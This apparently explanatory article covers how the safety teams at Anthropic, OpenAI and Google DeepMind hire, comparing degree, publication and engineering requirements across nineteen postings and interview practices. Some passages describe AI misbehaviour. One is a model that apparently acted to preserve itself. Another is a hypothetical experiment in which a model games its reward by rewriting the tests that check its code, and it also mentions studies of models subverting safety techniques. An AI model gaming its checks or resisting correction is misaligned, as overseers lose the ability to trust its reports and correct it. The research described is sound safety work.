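# What AI safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind look for when they hire, and whether a PhD is worth it

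## The teams, the jobs and the two ways of judging a researcher

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop some of the most capable AI models, and all three employ researchers to make those models safe. A safety team, whatever its company calls it, works on preventing harm from AI models or on keeping them aligned. An aligned model does what its developers and users intend and doesn't pursue some other goal it learned in training.

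The work is research, and universities have a settled way of judging researchers, based on degrees, published papers and the opinions of professors. The companies have kept only some of these criteria and added tests of their own. Which criteria they kept matters a lot to a student deciding whether to do a doctorate.

### The teams in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an Alignment team. Some of its researchers develop the methods and data that teach Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and others test whether it stays that way across a wide range of situations. The tests can be adversarial, and one sample project in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, an Anthropic job posting from January 2026, is to train language models to subvert the company's own safety techniques and see how well they succeed. Evan Hubinger was the alignment science lead in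 September 2026, when Stanciuc (2026) published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Anthropic's Interpretability team studies how language models work internally. According to Anthropic's summary of its research, the Frontier Red Team analyses what the newest models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems, and Societal Impacts looks at how people use AI in practice.

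OpenAI is harder to describe because it reorganised repeatedly in the summer of 2026. In July it merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who became VP of Research and Safety, as The Next Web reported. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI was still recruiting for Preparedness by name that August, in a posting on its site titled *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*.

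The Alignment team at OpenAI works on getting models to follow human intent in complicated or high-stakes situations, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment*. Several other teams belong to a division called Safety Systems, and together they cover most of a model's life cycle. One, described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*, looks for unsafe behaviour while a model is still in training. Another, described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, works on models that act on their own, and turns real incidents into training material so that the same failure doesn't happen twice. A third, described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, builds demonstrations of how future systems could go badly wrong. The boundaries between teams are loose, and OpenAI's *Hello World*, the introduction to its alignment blog, describes safety research as the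 shared work of many teams.

Google DeepMind's arrangement is the easiest for an outsider to follow. Its main group is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, led by Rohin Shah. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The team concentrates on existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could permanently wreck humanity's future. Its areas include interpretability, monitoring the written reasoning that models produce before they answer, and "amplified oversight", which means helping weak supervisors judge systems stronger than themselves (Shah and Farquhar, 2026, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*).

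In one of their cases, a model had behaved as though it was trying to preserve itself, and the interpretability researchers found that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour. Shah and Farquhar also say that the team used to avoid the day-to-day priorities of Gemini, Google's main model, but now works closely with the Gemini teams to get its methods into the finished product. That presumably raises the value of people who can make code work inside a very large system.

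### Scientists, engineers and "technical staff"

AI companies traditionally hired for two separate research jobs. A research scientist chose the questions and led the work, and a research engineer built and ran the experiments. The safety teams have mostly stopped separating the two. OpenAI advertises its Alignment job as "Research Engineer / Research Scientist", and wants someone who can start with a vague question about a model's behaviour and work through to deciding what the evidence supports. Google DeepMind's hiring notice, published with the July summary, describes its role as "member of technical staff", a single title that covers both jobs.

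As of July 2025, Anthropic's careers page, *Join the team*, explained the change by saying that the boundary between research and engineering dissolved when large models arrived. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a model behaves better when it suspects that someone is testing it. Finding out means building realistic test situations, running the model on them many times, scoring the results and checking that the scoring works. A researcher who hands all of that to a colleague has to wait for every answer, and may never see the odd result that would have changed the question. The engineer makes dozens of small choices about prompts and comparisons that determine what the result means, so both of them are doing science.

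The merger of research and engineering jobs isn't complete, though. In 2025 Anthropic said that all its research and engineering hires shared the title Member of Technical Staff. Yet MATS, an independent mentorship programme in AI safety, lists the Anthropic mentor Nicholas Carlini as a Research Scientist and his colleague Trenton Bricken as a Member of Technical Staff. Bricken works on Alignment Science and has a PhD in systems biology, so the title and the degree subject reveal little about the work. Interviews still separate researchers from engineers more than the jobs do. On its current careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews.

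It is more useful to sort research jobs by who picks the problem than by job title. A research lead chooses and directs research, and a research contributor carries out research that someone else directs. Leads need research taste, which is the ability to pick questions worth answering and to tell early which projects will fail. Contributors need some too, but can get by with less while they learn.

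### How a university would judge the same person

The academic route starts with a doctorate, which usually takes four to six years in computer science. The student works under a professor and tries to publish papers. In machine learning, the papers that count most appear at conferences, above all NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where anonymous reviewers read each submission and the organisers reject most of them. Other academics judge a researcher's publication record, or list of papers, by where the papers appeared, how many later papers cite them, and where the researcher's name falls in the list of authors, since the first author has usually done most of the work. Letters from professors who know the candidate provide information that the publication record doesn't include.

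This system suits a university department, which hires someone to run their own research programme for decades, often in a subfield that nobody else in the department understands. The department therefore relies heavily on outside experts, and it has time to wait for their verdicts. A company filling a place on an existing team has less reason to wait, and it can give the candidate a problem and watch them work on it. Companies also leave some of their research unpublished, including, according to Shah and Farquhar, most of their team's work on developing safeguards.

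Candidates for safety teams can therefore offer other evidence:

- Code: a public tool or a repeat of someone else's experiment, which an employer can open and run.
- A mentorship programme: a fixed-term, funded placement doing safety research under an established researcher, such as MATS or the four-month Anthropic Fellows Program.
- A forum post: an informal write-up of an argument or experiment on a site such as LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where people in the field can read it and pick holes in it.

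The categories overlap quite a bit. A placement can end in a conference paper, and the paper can come with code.

### What makes something a signal

A hiring signal is anything an employer can observe about a candidate and use to predict how well they will do the job. Papers and doctorates are signals, and so is an hour of watching someone fix a broken program. A signal is useful if people who would do the job well have it more often than people who would do it badly. How hard it was to earn doesn't matter in itself.

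Suppose, as a made-up example, that 60% of the people who would do well on a safety team have a conference paper, compared with 20% of those who would do badly. Seeing a paper then triples the odds that a candidate would do well. If both figures were 60%, the employer would learn nothing from seeing a paper, even one that took two years to write.

Arguments about whether "you need a PhD" tend to mash together three separate questions:

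1. Does the employer require it? If so, anyone without it is out, whatever else they have done.
2. Does it raise the odds? An employer can require nothing and still favour people who have it.
3. Can something else replace it? A doctorate might help a great deal, and three years of good research outside a university might help just as much.

A "no" to the first question doesn't answer the other two. A company's statement that it doesn't require a doctorate doesn't mean that a doctorate makes no difference, though a hopeful student may take it that way.

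Ana and Ben are two invented candidates. Ana has two papers at NeurIPS, but she writes weak code and needed a lot of help from a labmate to eventually get her experiments running. Ben has spent four years building software for training large models and writes excellent code, but he has never published anything. A university hiring a junior researcher would be interested in Ana's application. It would probably not look at Ben's code, because he has no doctorate or papers, and very little can replace those in university hiring.

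At a safety team, Ana's papers might well get her an interview, but she could then fail a practical test, since being good at choosing questions won't help her get a broken experiment working. Ben should do fine on the practical test, but he may not get that far, because someone skimming his CV would see no sign that he can do research or cares about safety. A few months on a small, public safety project might fix that. So even at one employer, a paper can help a lot at one stage of hiring and hardly at all at the next.

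### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence about what the teams want comes from what the companies say, what hiring managers report, and records of whom the companies hire, and all three sources have problems.

Company statements are official, easy to find and the best guide to formal requirements, but they are also partly advertising. A company risks little by saying that it welcomes all backgrounds, and the wording can stay up for a long time. Anthropic said that about half of its technical staff had PhDs in July 2025, and gave the same figure in November 2026. The share may have held steady for those sixteen months, or Anthropic may not have recounted. By August 2026 OpenAI's Alignment posting had been up for two years, according to FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a small independent tracker of job adverts. OpenAI may have rewritten the text, but an advert that old looks more like an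 open call for applications than a description of one vacancy.

Hiring managers know things that careers pages leave out, such as why good candidates fail. The Google DeepMind notice comes close to a hiring manager's account because the team wrote it. The team says it expects most people who decline to use coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct code with little human help) to fail its engineering interviews. But a manager draws on one team and a limited number of cases. Managers also see how their hires turn out but almost never how the people they rejected would have done, so they can be wrong for years about what predicts success.

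Hiring records show what companies do rather than what they say, but they usually leave out rejected applicants. Anthropic reports that about half of its technical staff have PhDs. If 30% of applicants had PhDs, the company hired PhD holders at more than twice the rate of everyone else, but if 70% did, it hired them at less than half the rate. The figure is consistent with either case. It also covers all technical staff, with no separate count for the safety teams.

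Individual careers have the same gap, and their causes are also hard to separate. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, describes how each of them came to the company. Tomek Korbak did a doctorate on training language models to be aligned and then worked on those techniques at Anthropic. Jasmine Wang had been an OpenAI intern in 2019 and later led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies misaligned AI. The letter mentions a doctorate only for Korbak, which looks like decent evidence that other routes work. Before joining OpenAI, the three had also started a well-known position paper together, and two of them were lead authors. An outsider can't tell whether the paper, their previous jobs or the people they had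 met got them hired.

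## What the job postings ask for

Every job posting mixes requirements with preferences, and the three companies separate them differently. Google DeepMind advertises through Google, which lists minimum and preferred qualifications separately for each job. Anthropic describes who "may be a good fit", adds what strong candidates may also have, and puts its formal education requirement near the bottom, next to the visa policy. OpenAI writes a single list that starts "You might thrive in this role if you", and sets no formal minimum. So a PhD on Google DeepMind's minimum list is a requirement, though one that allows exceptions, while a PhD on OpenAI's list is more like part of a description of the person the team has in mind.

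Nineteen postings for safety jobs, most from 2026, give a fairly detailed picture of what the companies say they want, though not of whom they hire. Job boards carry copies of many of these postings, and a copy can differ from the original or stay up after the original is taken down, so the dates matter.

### Degrees

Anthropic recently loosened the wording for its main alignment job. The newest version, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), requires at least a bachelor's degree or an equivalent combination of education, training "and/or experience". In the same posting, Anthropic tells candidates that they need no formal education credentials. The two lines are consistent if work experience alone can count as the equivalent of a degree, which the "and/or" appears to allow.

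The earlier version, on Anthropic's own application board, requires a bachelor's degree "in a related field or equivalent experience". The new wording lets candidates combine education and experience, so someone who left university after two years and then worked as a programmer for three can count both, instead of having to argue that the job alone was equivalent to a degree. Candidates can also now show a background in the field through coursework, training or work, so a philosophy graduate with a few years in machine learning should qualify. The London version, *Research Engineer / Scientist*, has the same change.

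This rule probably comes from the company, not the Alignment team, since Anthropic has used the old wording, word for word, in postings for very different teams. Immigration law may be part of the reason. The H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, is for jobs that normally require a bachelor's degree or its equivalent, so a company that sponsors visas has a reason to keep such a line in all its postings.

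Two other Anthropic teams have listed graduate degrees in their postings. *Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning*, a job training models to have better judgement and character, lists a master's degree or PhD "or equivalent experience". *Research Scientist/Engineer, Honesty*, a job working to stop models from making things up, lists a master's or PhD with no alternative. But further down the same page, Anthropic repeats its usual rule that a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience is enough, so candidates without a graduate degree can still qualify. Neither posting requires a PhD, since both accept a master's.

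Anthropic's posting for *Research Scientist, Interpretability* doesn't mention a higher degree, but the company wants a strong track record of scientific research in any field, plus some work on interpretability. Most people with a record like that got it by doing a doctorate. The bar may well be higher for this job than on the teams that mention a PhD.

OpenAI is the least consistent of the three about degrees. For its general Alignment job, it lists a PhD or equivalent research experience in computer science, cognitive science or a similar field. For a senior job in misalignment research, it describes a PhD, a master's degree or equivalent experience as "nice to have but not required". For *Researcher, Safety Oversight*, another senior job, it lists a "Ph.D. or other degree", which taken literally includes a bachelor's degree. But because that wording omits "or equivalent", it is stricter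 for people without a degree than anything on Anthropic's pages.

OpenAI mentions no degree in five more postings. The *Researcher, Alignment Science* works on training models to follow instructions and admit their mistakes. The *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* studies whether a model's written reasoning gives its overseers useful warning of bad behaviour, and the *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* builds systems that supervise AI agents. The other two postings are for the Agent Safety team's training and evaluation job and its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Oversight and System Mitigations* role.

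Google DeepMind sticks closer to the old division between engineers and scientists. A bachelor's degree or "equivalent practical experience" is the minimum for all four of its engineering jobs:

- Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026)
- Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026)
- Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026)
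- Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Safety Oversight, DeepMind* (2026)

The last two also list a PhD among the preferred qualifications. For scientists, the minimum is usually a PhD or equivalent practical experience. Google DeepMind used that wording in a March 2026 posting for a research scientist on Gemini Safety and in *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*. (Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves.) The exception is Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026), which sets a bachelor's degree as the minimum.

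Ten of the nineteen postings mention nothing above a bachelor's degree, and none makes a doctorate an absolute requirement.

| Company | Role | Date | Degree | Papers | Engineering | Safety experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Engineer / Scientist, Alignment | 30 June 2026 | Bachelor's or equivalent | A plus | Significant software, ML or research engineering | Some familiarity |
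| Anthropic | Scientist / Engineer, Alignment Finetuning | 2025 | Master's/PhD or equivalent; formal minimum bachelor's or equivalent | A plus | Strong programming; has implemented ML research | A plus |
| Anthropic | Scientist / Engineer, Honesty | 2025 | Master's/PhD; formal minimum bachelor's or equivalent | A plus | Strong Python; has finetuned language models in industry | Interest only |
| Anthropic | Scientist, Interpretability | Undated | Bachelor's or equivalent | Not named, but strong research record | Python; everyone writes code | Some interpretability work |
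| OpenAI | Alignment | Online Nov 2026 | PhD or equivalent research experience | Not named | Strong, on large ML systems | Deep understanding of alignment methods |
| OpenAI | Alignment Science | Undated | None named | Not named | Excellent; hands-on with large models | Related ML research is enough |
| OpenAI | CoT Monitorability | Online Aug 2026 | None named | Not named | Hands-on with large models | Depth in alignment or related ML research |
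| OpenAI | Alignment Oversight | 12 May 2026 | None named | Not named | Strong; hands-on with large models | Related ML research is enough |
| OpenAI | Misalignment Research (senior) | 29 April 2026 | Nice to have | One of three ways to show a record | At ease in large codebases | 4+ years in safety, security or similar |
| OpenAI | Safety Oversight (senior) | Undated | "Ph.D. or other degree" | Not named | 4+ years of research engineering | 4+ years |
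| OpenAI | Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations | Online Sept 2026 | None named | Not named | Proven engineering or applied research | Not needed |
| OpenAI | Agent Safety, Oversight and Mitigations | Online Sept 2026 | None named | Not named | Strong systems or security instincts | Not needed |
| Google DeepMind | Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment | 14 Aug 2026 | Bachelor's or equivalent | Not named | 3 years in software, ML engineering or ML research | Preferred |
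| Google DeepMind | Engineer, Loss of Control | 19 April 2026 | Bachelor's or equivalent | Not named | 5 years | Required (frontier model risk) |
| Google DeepMind | Scientist, Loss of Control | 15 June 2026 | Bachelor's or equivalent | Not named | 2 years | Required (frontier model risk) |
| Google DeepMind | Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations | 18 June 2026 | Bachelor's or equivalent; PhD preferred | Preferred, as an alternative to a PhD | 5 years of software development | Preferred |
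| Google DeepMind | Engineer, Safety Oversight | 24 July 2026 | Bachelor's or equivalent; master's/PhD preferred | Not required | 3 years building and shipping products | Not required |
| Google DeepMind | Scientist, Gemini Safety | 12 March 2026 | PhD or equivalent | A plus | Significant post-training experience | A plus |
| Google DeepMind | Senior Staff Scientist, Gemini Safety | June 2026 | PhD or equivalent | At least one required | 6 years in ML and language modelling | Not required |

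### Papers

Papers matter far less in these postings than they would in an advert for a university job. Only the senior staff job at Google DeepMind requires one, and a single publication at a machine learning conference or journal is enough. The posting doesn't require first authorship or a minimum number of citations. Anyone who has spent years in academic machine learning will already meet this requirement, but it excludes people who, like Ben in the earlier example, have worked for years inside a company without publishing.

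Anthropic lists papers in machine learning, language processing or AI safety as a bonus for its main alignment job. Google DeepMind prefers candidates for its engineering job in safety mitigations to have any one of a PhD, equivalent practical experience or publications. This is unusual, and it means a couple of conference papers would satisfy the preference as well as a doctorate would.

For the misalignment job, OpenAI wants a strong research track record and accepts publications, open-source projects or "high-impact internal work" as evidence. The last option helps people from other AI companies, whose best research may be unpublished. OpenAI can read a paper or run someone's code, but it can't inspect a rival's internal projects, so it presumably has to rely on interviews and on people who saw the work.

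Seven of OpenAI's eight postings don't mention earlier papers, though several of the jobs involve writing new ones. The three jobs on monitorability, oversight and alignment science all include producing publishable research when the results are good enough. The omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't care whether applicants can write a paper. It may expect applications to show this without asking, or care more about the experiments than about where they were published.

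### Engineering and safety experience

Engineering experience is the only thing all nineteen postings ask for. Anthropic's main alignment posting lists significant engineering experience first, followed by only "some experience contributing to empirical AI research projects". Its list of extras includes both papers and experience with Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines.

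Three OpenAI postings ask for strong hands-on experience "training, evaluating, or debugging large ML models". Any one of the three counts, which helps students. Almost no university group can afford to train a large model from scratch, but testing how an existing one behaves is feasible on a small budget.

For Alignment Science, OpenAI also values a record in technical problem solving, and gives competitive programming, maths contests and systems work as examples, none of which is research. A contest medal shows that someone can solve hard, well-defined problems quickly, which is a different skill from deciding which problem is worth solving. OpenAI also accepts "similarly rigorous engineering and research projects", so applicants don't need contest experience.

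Some of the preferences seem hastily written. In July 2026, Google DeepMind advertised for a safety oversight engineer, preferably with three years of experience writing code and running experiments with coding agents. Coding agents in anything like their current form barely existed three years earlier, so hardly anyone could have fully met this preference. The team probably wants people who use these tools fluently.

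The safety experience the companies want varies more than anything else in the table. For the Agent Safety job in training and evaluations, OpenAI explicitly welcomes people who have only recently decided that safety matters. For the team's other job, it would welcome a background in security or in controlling AI systems but doesn't require one. Anthropic wants "some familiarity" with technical safety research, which a few months of reading and a small project could provide. At the other extreme, OpenAI's senior safety oversight job requires at least four years in AI safety. Google DeepMind's two Loss of Control jobs require experience of "frontier model risk", meaning risk from the most advanced models, and of working somewhere that develops such models.

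Those last two conditions are more restrictive than a PhD requirement, because thousands of people finish computer science doctorates every year and only a few organisations build frontier models. A new PhD graduate with excellent papers would not meet the Loss of Control minimum, but someone with a bachelor's degree and two years at the right company might.

### Seniority and job title

Google DeepMind comes closest to the academic pattern of requiring more scholarly credentials for more senior positions. Its AGI Safety engineers need a bachelor's degree and three years of experience, and the job pays a US base salary of $174,000 to $253,000. The senior staff scientist on Gemini needs a PhD or equivalent, six years in machine learning and a publication, and that job pays $262,000 to $365,000.

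The Loss of Control team breaks this pattern. Google DeepMind advertised for an engineer on the team in April 2026 and a scientist in June. The minimum requirements and pay were almost identical, but the engineer needed five years of experience and the scientist two. Perhaps the team thought a scientist could learn the engineering on the job, or perhaps the April advert attracted too few people and the team relaxed the requirement.

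The title on a posting may not match the eventual job title. In the London version of its AGI Safety engineer posting, from July 2026, Google DeepMind says it has openings for both research scientists and software engineers, depending on the applicant's background. Someone could therefore apply to an engineering posting that requires only a bachelor's degree and be hired as a research scientist. In the safety team's own hiring notice, Google DeepMind likewise says that applicants don't necessarily need to be experienced researchers, because some roles depend more on engineering, but that its researchers need to be fairly skilled engineers.

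For senior jobs, OpenAI adds requirements for experience and a track record more than for degrees. It asks for at least four years of relevant work in both senior jobs, and the degree is explicitly optional in one of them. Pay doesn't rise with the degree requirement either. The Agent Safety jobs, which require no degree or safety background, pay $380,000 to $500,000, the same range as the senior oversight job, for which OpenAI wants a degree and four years in the field. Pay for the general Alignment job, which requires a PhD or equivalent, starts lower, at $295,000.

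Anthropic mostly avoids specifying years of experience by using one posting for several levels, so early-career applicants and those with ten years of experience see the same requirements. According to its newest alignment posting, the years required depend on the job's internal level, and Anthropic doesn't publish those levels.

### How much "or equivalent" concedes

Thirteen of the nineteen postings mention a degree "or equivalent". Candidates without the degree may therefore apply, but their chances depend partly on which degree their experience has to match.

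OpenAI's Alignment job asks for equivalent experience *in research*, while Google DeepMind asks for equivalent *practical* experience, which is broader. Ben, who has spent four years building software for training large models, could make a decent case under Google DeepMind's wording. He would struggle under OpenAI's, because he has never had to turn a vague question into an experiment and defend the result. Someone who spent the same four years running experiments at a safety nonprofit would meet both requirements.

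None of the three companies says how many years of work equal a doctorate. Google DeepMind's senior staff job requires six years of machine learning experience on top of a PhD or its equivalent. A candidate without a doctorate needs only those six years if they count towards both requirements, but something like ten to twelve if the equivalent of a doctorate is counted separately. Google DeepMind doesn't explain which reading is right. The publication requirement has no "or equivalent", so candidates without a doctorate still need a published paper.

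The phrase also seems to be standard at Google. Google DeepMind's *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026), a job outside safety, has the same wording. This makes the phrase weaker evidence about the safety teams, because a safety manager may never have thought about it.

An older Google DeepMind posting, *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety / AGI Safety & Alignment*, which closed in early 2025, is more informative than the wording "PhD or equivalent practical experience". The company wanted extensive research experience with deep learning or large general-purpose models, and gave a PhD in machine learning as an example. It listed a PhD and a record of publications separately, as advantages. This makes clear that the employer wants research experience and that a doctorate is one common way to get it, while "equivalent practical experience" doesn't specify what applicants without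 a PhD need.

Some postings don't ask for a higher degree at all, which is the best reason to believe that companies mean it when they write "or equivalent". OpenAI advertises five safety research jobs without naming any degree, so it probably doesn't reject applicants to a sixth because they lack a PhD. About half of Anthropic's technical staff, across all its teams, have no doctorate, which also suggests that a PhD isn't required. Still, "or equivalent" doesn't bind a company, because it can always decide that an applicant's experience isn't equivalent.

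### What the wording leaves out

The postings list criteria but don't specify how strongly an applicant must meet each one. Anthropic lists the same criteria for its alignment job in London as in San Francisco, but warns London applicants that they may hear nothing back without "an unusually strong fit", because it is prioritizing the growth of its San Francisco teams. Two equally good applicants who meet every criterion could therefore get different results because they applied to different offices.

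The pay for the San Francisco job points to the same problem. Anthropic offered $315,000 to $340,000 in January 2026 and $350,000 to $500,000 by March, with the same criteria. The March range is wide enough that it presumably covers people with very different amounts of experience, even though the job description is the same for all of them.

Formal postings can also omit qualities that a team cares about a great deal. In its hiring notice, Google DeepMind's safety team lists "mission alignment" first among the qualities it especially wants, meaning that a person accepts that AGI might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that the team has a responsibility to act. It also wants self-starters and people who put the team first. Google's formal posting for the same team includes none of this in its qualifications.

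Postings also don't show how many people of each type a team wants. In an informal 2025 hiring post, Google DeepMind's safety team advertised for both scientists and engineers, but said that the first batch would lean towards engineers and that it expected a more even split later in the year. Scientists and engineers who applied in the same week therefore faced different odds, which they could learn only from the informal post.

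Google DeepMind's adverts for the senior staff job on Gemini dated June 5 and June 10, 2026 list the same minimum qualifications but different preferences. On June 5 the company preferred people who had shipped post-training systems based on reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good behaviour, and it neither required nor preferred a background in safety. On June 10 it preferred five years of experience in safety or alignment. The adverts may be for two separate vacancies, or the second may be a revision of the first.

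Some postings are not for a current vacancy. After filling its positions for 2025, Anthropic kept its Alignment Finetuning and Honesty job pages open as "expressions of interest" and told applicants that they might not hear back until the new year. In March 2026, it listed the finetuning job at the higher salary range (Anthropic, 2026), and a job board has since marked it as filled.

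## Engineering skill and how it is tested

Safety teams want engineering experience even from people they hire as scientists, because much of what can go wrong in a safety experiment is in the code.

### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a team suspects that a model that learns to cheat at programming also becomes less honest about other things. To test this, the team trains two copies of one model on the same 500 programming exercises. The "loophole" copy can get full marks by rewriting the tests that check its code. For the "locked" copy, the team locks the test files. If the hypothesis is right, the loophole copy should later give more dishonest answers than the locked copy on tasks unrelated to programming.

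To train the model, the team needs a sealed environment where the model's code can run, a program that scores each attempt, and a training loop that adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. A weak engineer may never get past this stage because the run keeps crashing after nine hours. A bug that nobody notices does more damage than a crash. For example, if the scoring program counts any attempt that runs out of time as a pass, both copies learn to write very slow code, and the loophole copy never learns to rewrite the tests. The team then finds no difference between the copies and concludes that cheating doesn't spread, even though it never trained a model to cheat.

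**Evaluation.** Each copy now answers 300 questions where honesty means admitting something awkward, such as not having found a file. Another model grades the answers and marks 36 of the loophole copy's (12%) and 24 of the locked copy's (8%) as dishonest. The gap seems to support the hypothesis, but it could also arise if the loophole copy writes longer answers, because the software cuts every answer off at a fixed length. An answer that loses its admission this way looks evasive to the grader, and twelve of these would account for the entire gap. To catch the problem, someone has to read the raw answers and ask why some stop mid-sentence.

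**Analysis.** Even without bugs, 36 against 24 is weak evidence. If the two copies were equally honest, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. With 1,200 questions per copy and the same percentages, that probability falls to about one in a thousand. But extra questions can't rule out a fluke in the training, so the team should also repeat the training several times from different random starting points. That could take three days or two months, depending largely on how well the training code is written.

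Deciding to read the cut-off answers takes both scientific judgement and knowledge of the software. Anthropic says all its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author. That is decent evidence that its engineers do more than support other people's research, even though the company's job titles don't clearly separate engineers from researchers.

### How the three companies interview

Anthropic runs its technical interviews over Google Meet, using the browser-based coding tools Colab and CodeSignal. Candidates can look things up but should know basic syntax and standard libraries well enough not to lose time on them. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) bars candidates from using AI in live interviews and take-home tests unless the company says otherwise. These rules were still in force in late October 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic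 manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026).

Time pressure seems to be a large part of the difficulty. A senior candidate told Hello Interview, a company that sells interview preparation, that Anthropic's coding rounds are "very focussed on speed" and require getting several parts of a problem working within an hour. For software engineers, Hello Interview lists a recruiter call, sometimes a timed coding project, a live coding screen of about an hour, and then a longer round with more coding, system design and conversations about Anthropic's mission. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, Bloomberg Businessweek counted up to five rounds, including a "culture interview" about values and ethical dilemmas. These accounts aren't specific to the safety teams, which may interview differently.

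Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, but doesn't explain why. Presumably the researcher interviews test something engineers tend to do badly, such as experimental design. The company promises engineers as much say in its direction as anyone else. Ben, the invented engineer with no publications, can easily follow the advice, but it is less useful to someone with a doctorate who also codes well. The choice of role matters because Anthropic asks rejected candidates to wait 12 months before reapplying unless their experience or skills have materially changed.

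At OpenAI, candidates who pass the CV review and an introductory call take one or more skills tests. OpenAI's *Interview guide* says these could be a pair-coding session, a take-home project or a technical test, depending on the team. Finalists then spend four to six hours with four to six people. In engineering interviews, the company looks for good design, high-quality code, optimal performance and thorough tests. It calls itself "not credential-driven", which fits the many OpenAI postings that name no degree. OpenAI (2025) also advises applicants to understand the question before they start coding, and says it cares less about a correct answer than about how they reached it.

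Interview coaching companies make OpenAI's interviews sound harsher. Rora, whose advice appears in Harvard FAS's *How to get and ace interviews at OpenAI* (2025), warns that candidates must be "a coding machine". It says the process is much more about coding than research, with very hard questions on ordinary software engineering rather than machine learning. But Exponent's *OpenAI Research Engineer Interview Guide*, which draws on candidates' reports, includes plenty of machine learning: debugging a transformer (the type of network behind language models), statistics and information theory, as well as coding for systems spread over many machines. Rora may have been describing interviews for other jobs. Both firms sell interview preparation, so they have a reason to make the interviews sound frightening.

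OpenAI's guide doesn't mention AI tools. It is undated, and the technical reading it recommends is a textbook from 2016 and an online course from 2018, so it may predate coding agents. Applicants should ask their recruiter what is allowed.

Of the three safety teams, Google DeepMind's gives the fullest account of its hiring process. Applicants should attach a short note with one paragraph on why they would fit and another on why they want the job, and a person reads it. After screening the CVs and notes, the team holds a short interview designed so that heavy practice doesn't help. It includes none of the stock coding puzzles that people rehearse on LeetCode. Fairly few candidates go on to about four remote interviews, and very few reach the final stage, where they are matched with a team. The process usually takes at least a couple of months.

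Candidates can use coding agents without limit in every engineering interview. The team mostly cares how productive someone will be with strong agents, so it warns people who decline to use them.

The rest of Google is moving the same way, but more cautiously. In the second half of 2026 it planned to start letting some software engineering candidates use an AI assistant in one round, where they find bugs in existing code and improve its performance. Interviewers would mark them on prompting, checking the output and debugging, according to an internal document described in Entrepreneur's *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews*. Northeastern University's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026) explains that the pilot covers junior and mid-level jobs on selected US teams.

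Someone applying to both Anthropic and Google DeepMind's safety team should practise writing code quickly and unaided for Anthropic's test, and getting an agent to write code for Google DeepMind's.

### What the test measures once agents are allowed

The best-documented attempt to test candidates who have AI help comes from outside safety, from the Anthropic performance optimization team, which makes code run faster on AI chips. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, by Tristan Hume, a lead on that team, describes a take-home test the team has used since early 2024. Candidates speed up a program on a simulated chip and may use AI, an exception to Anthropic's usual rule. More than 1,000 people have taken the test.

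By May 2025, over half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Then Claude Opus 4 beat almost every human result within the four-hour limit. Hume rebuilt the test around the point where that model began to struggle, and cut the time to two hours. The new version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best two-hour human score, which came from a candidate who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model. A high score could now mean either that the candidate was very skilled or that the agent had done the work.

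Some colleagues suggested banning AI from the test, but Hume didn't want to, since people could use it on the job. He switched to puzzles in a tiny, deliberately strange programming language, probably unlike most of what the model had seen. In January 2026 he reported that early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work. He was sad to lose the old test's realism and wondered how long the new one would last. Models have improved a lot since then.

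Hume says his engineers still have plenty to do, but their work is now mostly hard debugging, system design, analysing performance, working out how to verify that systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. He also says these skills are hard to test objectively without a lot of time, which makes it difficult to design a one-hour interview.

In October 2026 Felix Rieseberg, who has led engineering on Claude's apps, dropped the coding interview for his own team at Anthropic because he no longer learned anything useful from it. TechSpot reported that he hasn't settled on a replacement and for now looks through portfolios for small prototypes that show taste and clear thinking. Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, replied that she would rather watch candidates work with AI agents. In a ZipRecruiter survey from the same month, however, around 70% of employers had moved their skills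 tests to supervised or in-person sessions to keep AI out.

Remembering syntax, typing quickly and knowing standard algorithms by heart are losing value. In the honesty experiment, an agent could write the scoring program and the evaluation software in minutes, but the two worst bugs produced no error message. An agent can also write a tidy-looking scoring program that counts timeouts as passes. A productive person tells the agent exactly what counts as a pass, checks a few odd cases, and reads 20 raw answers before believing the percentages.

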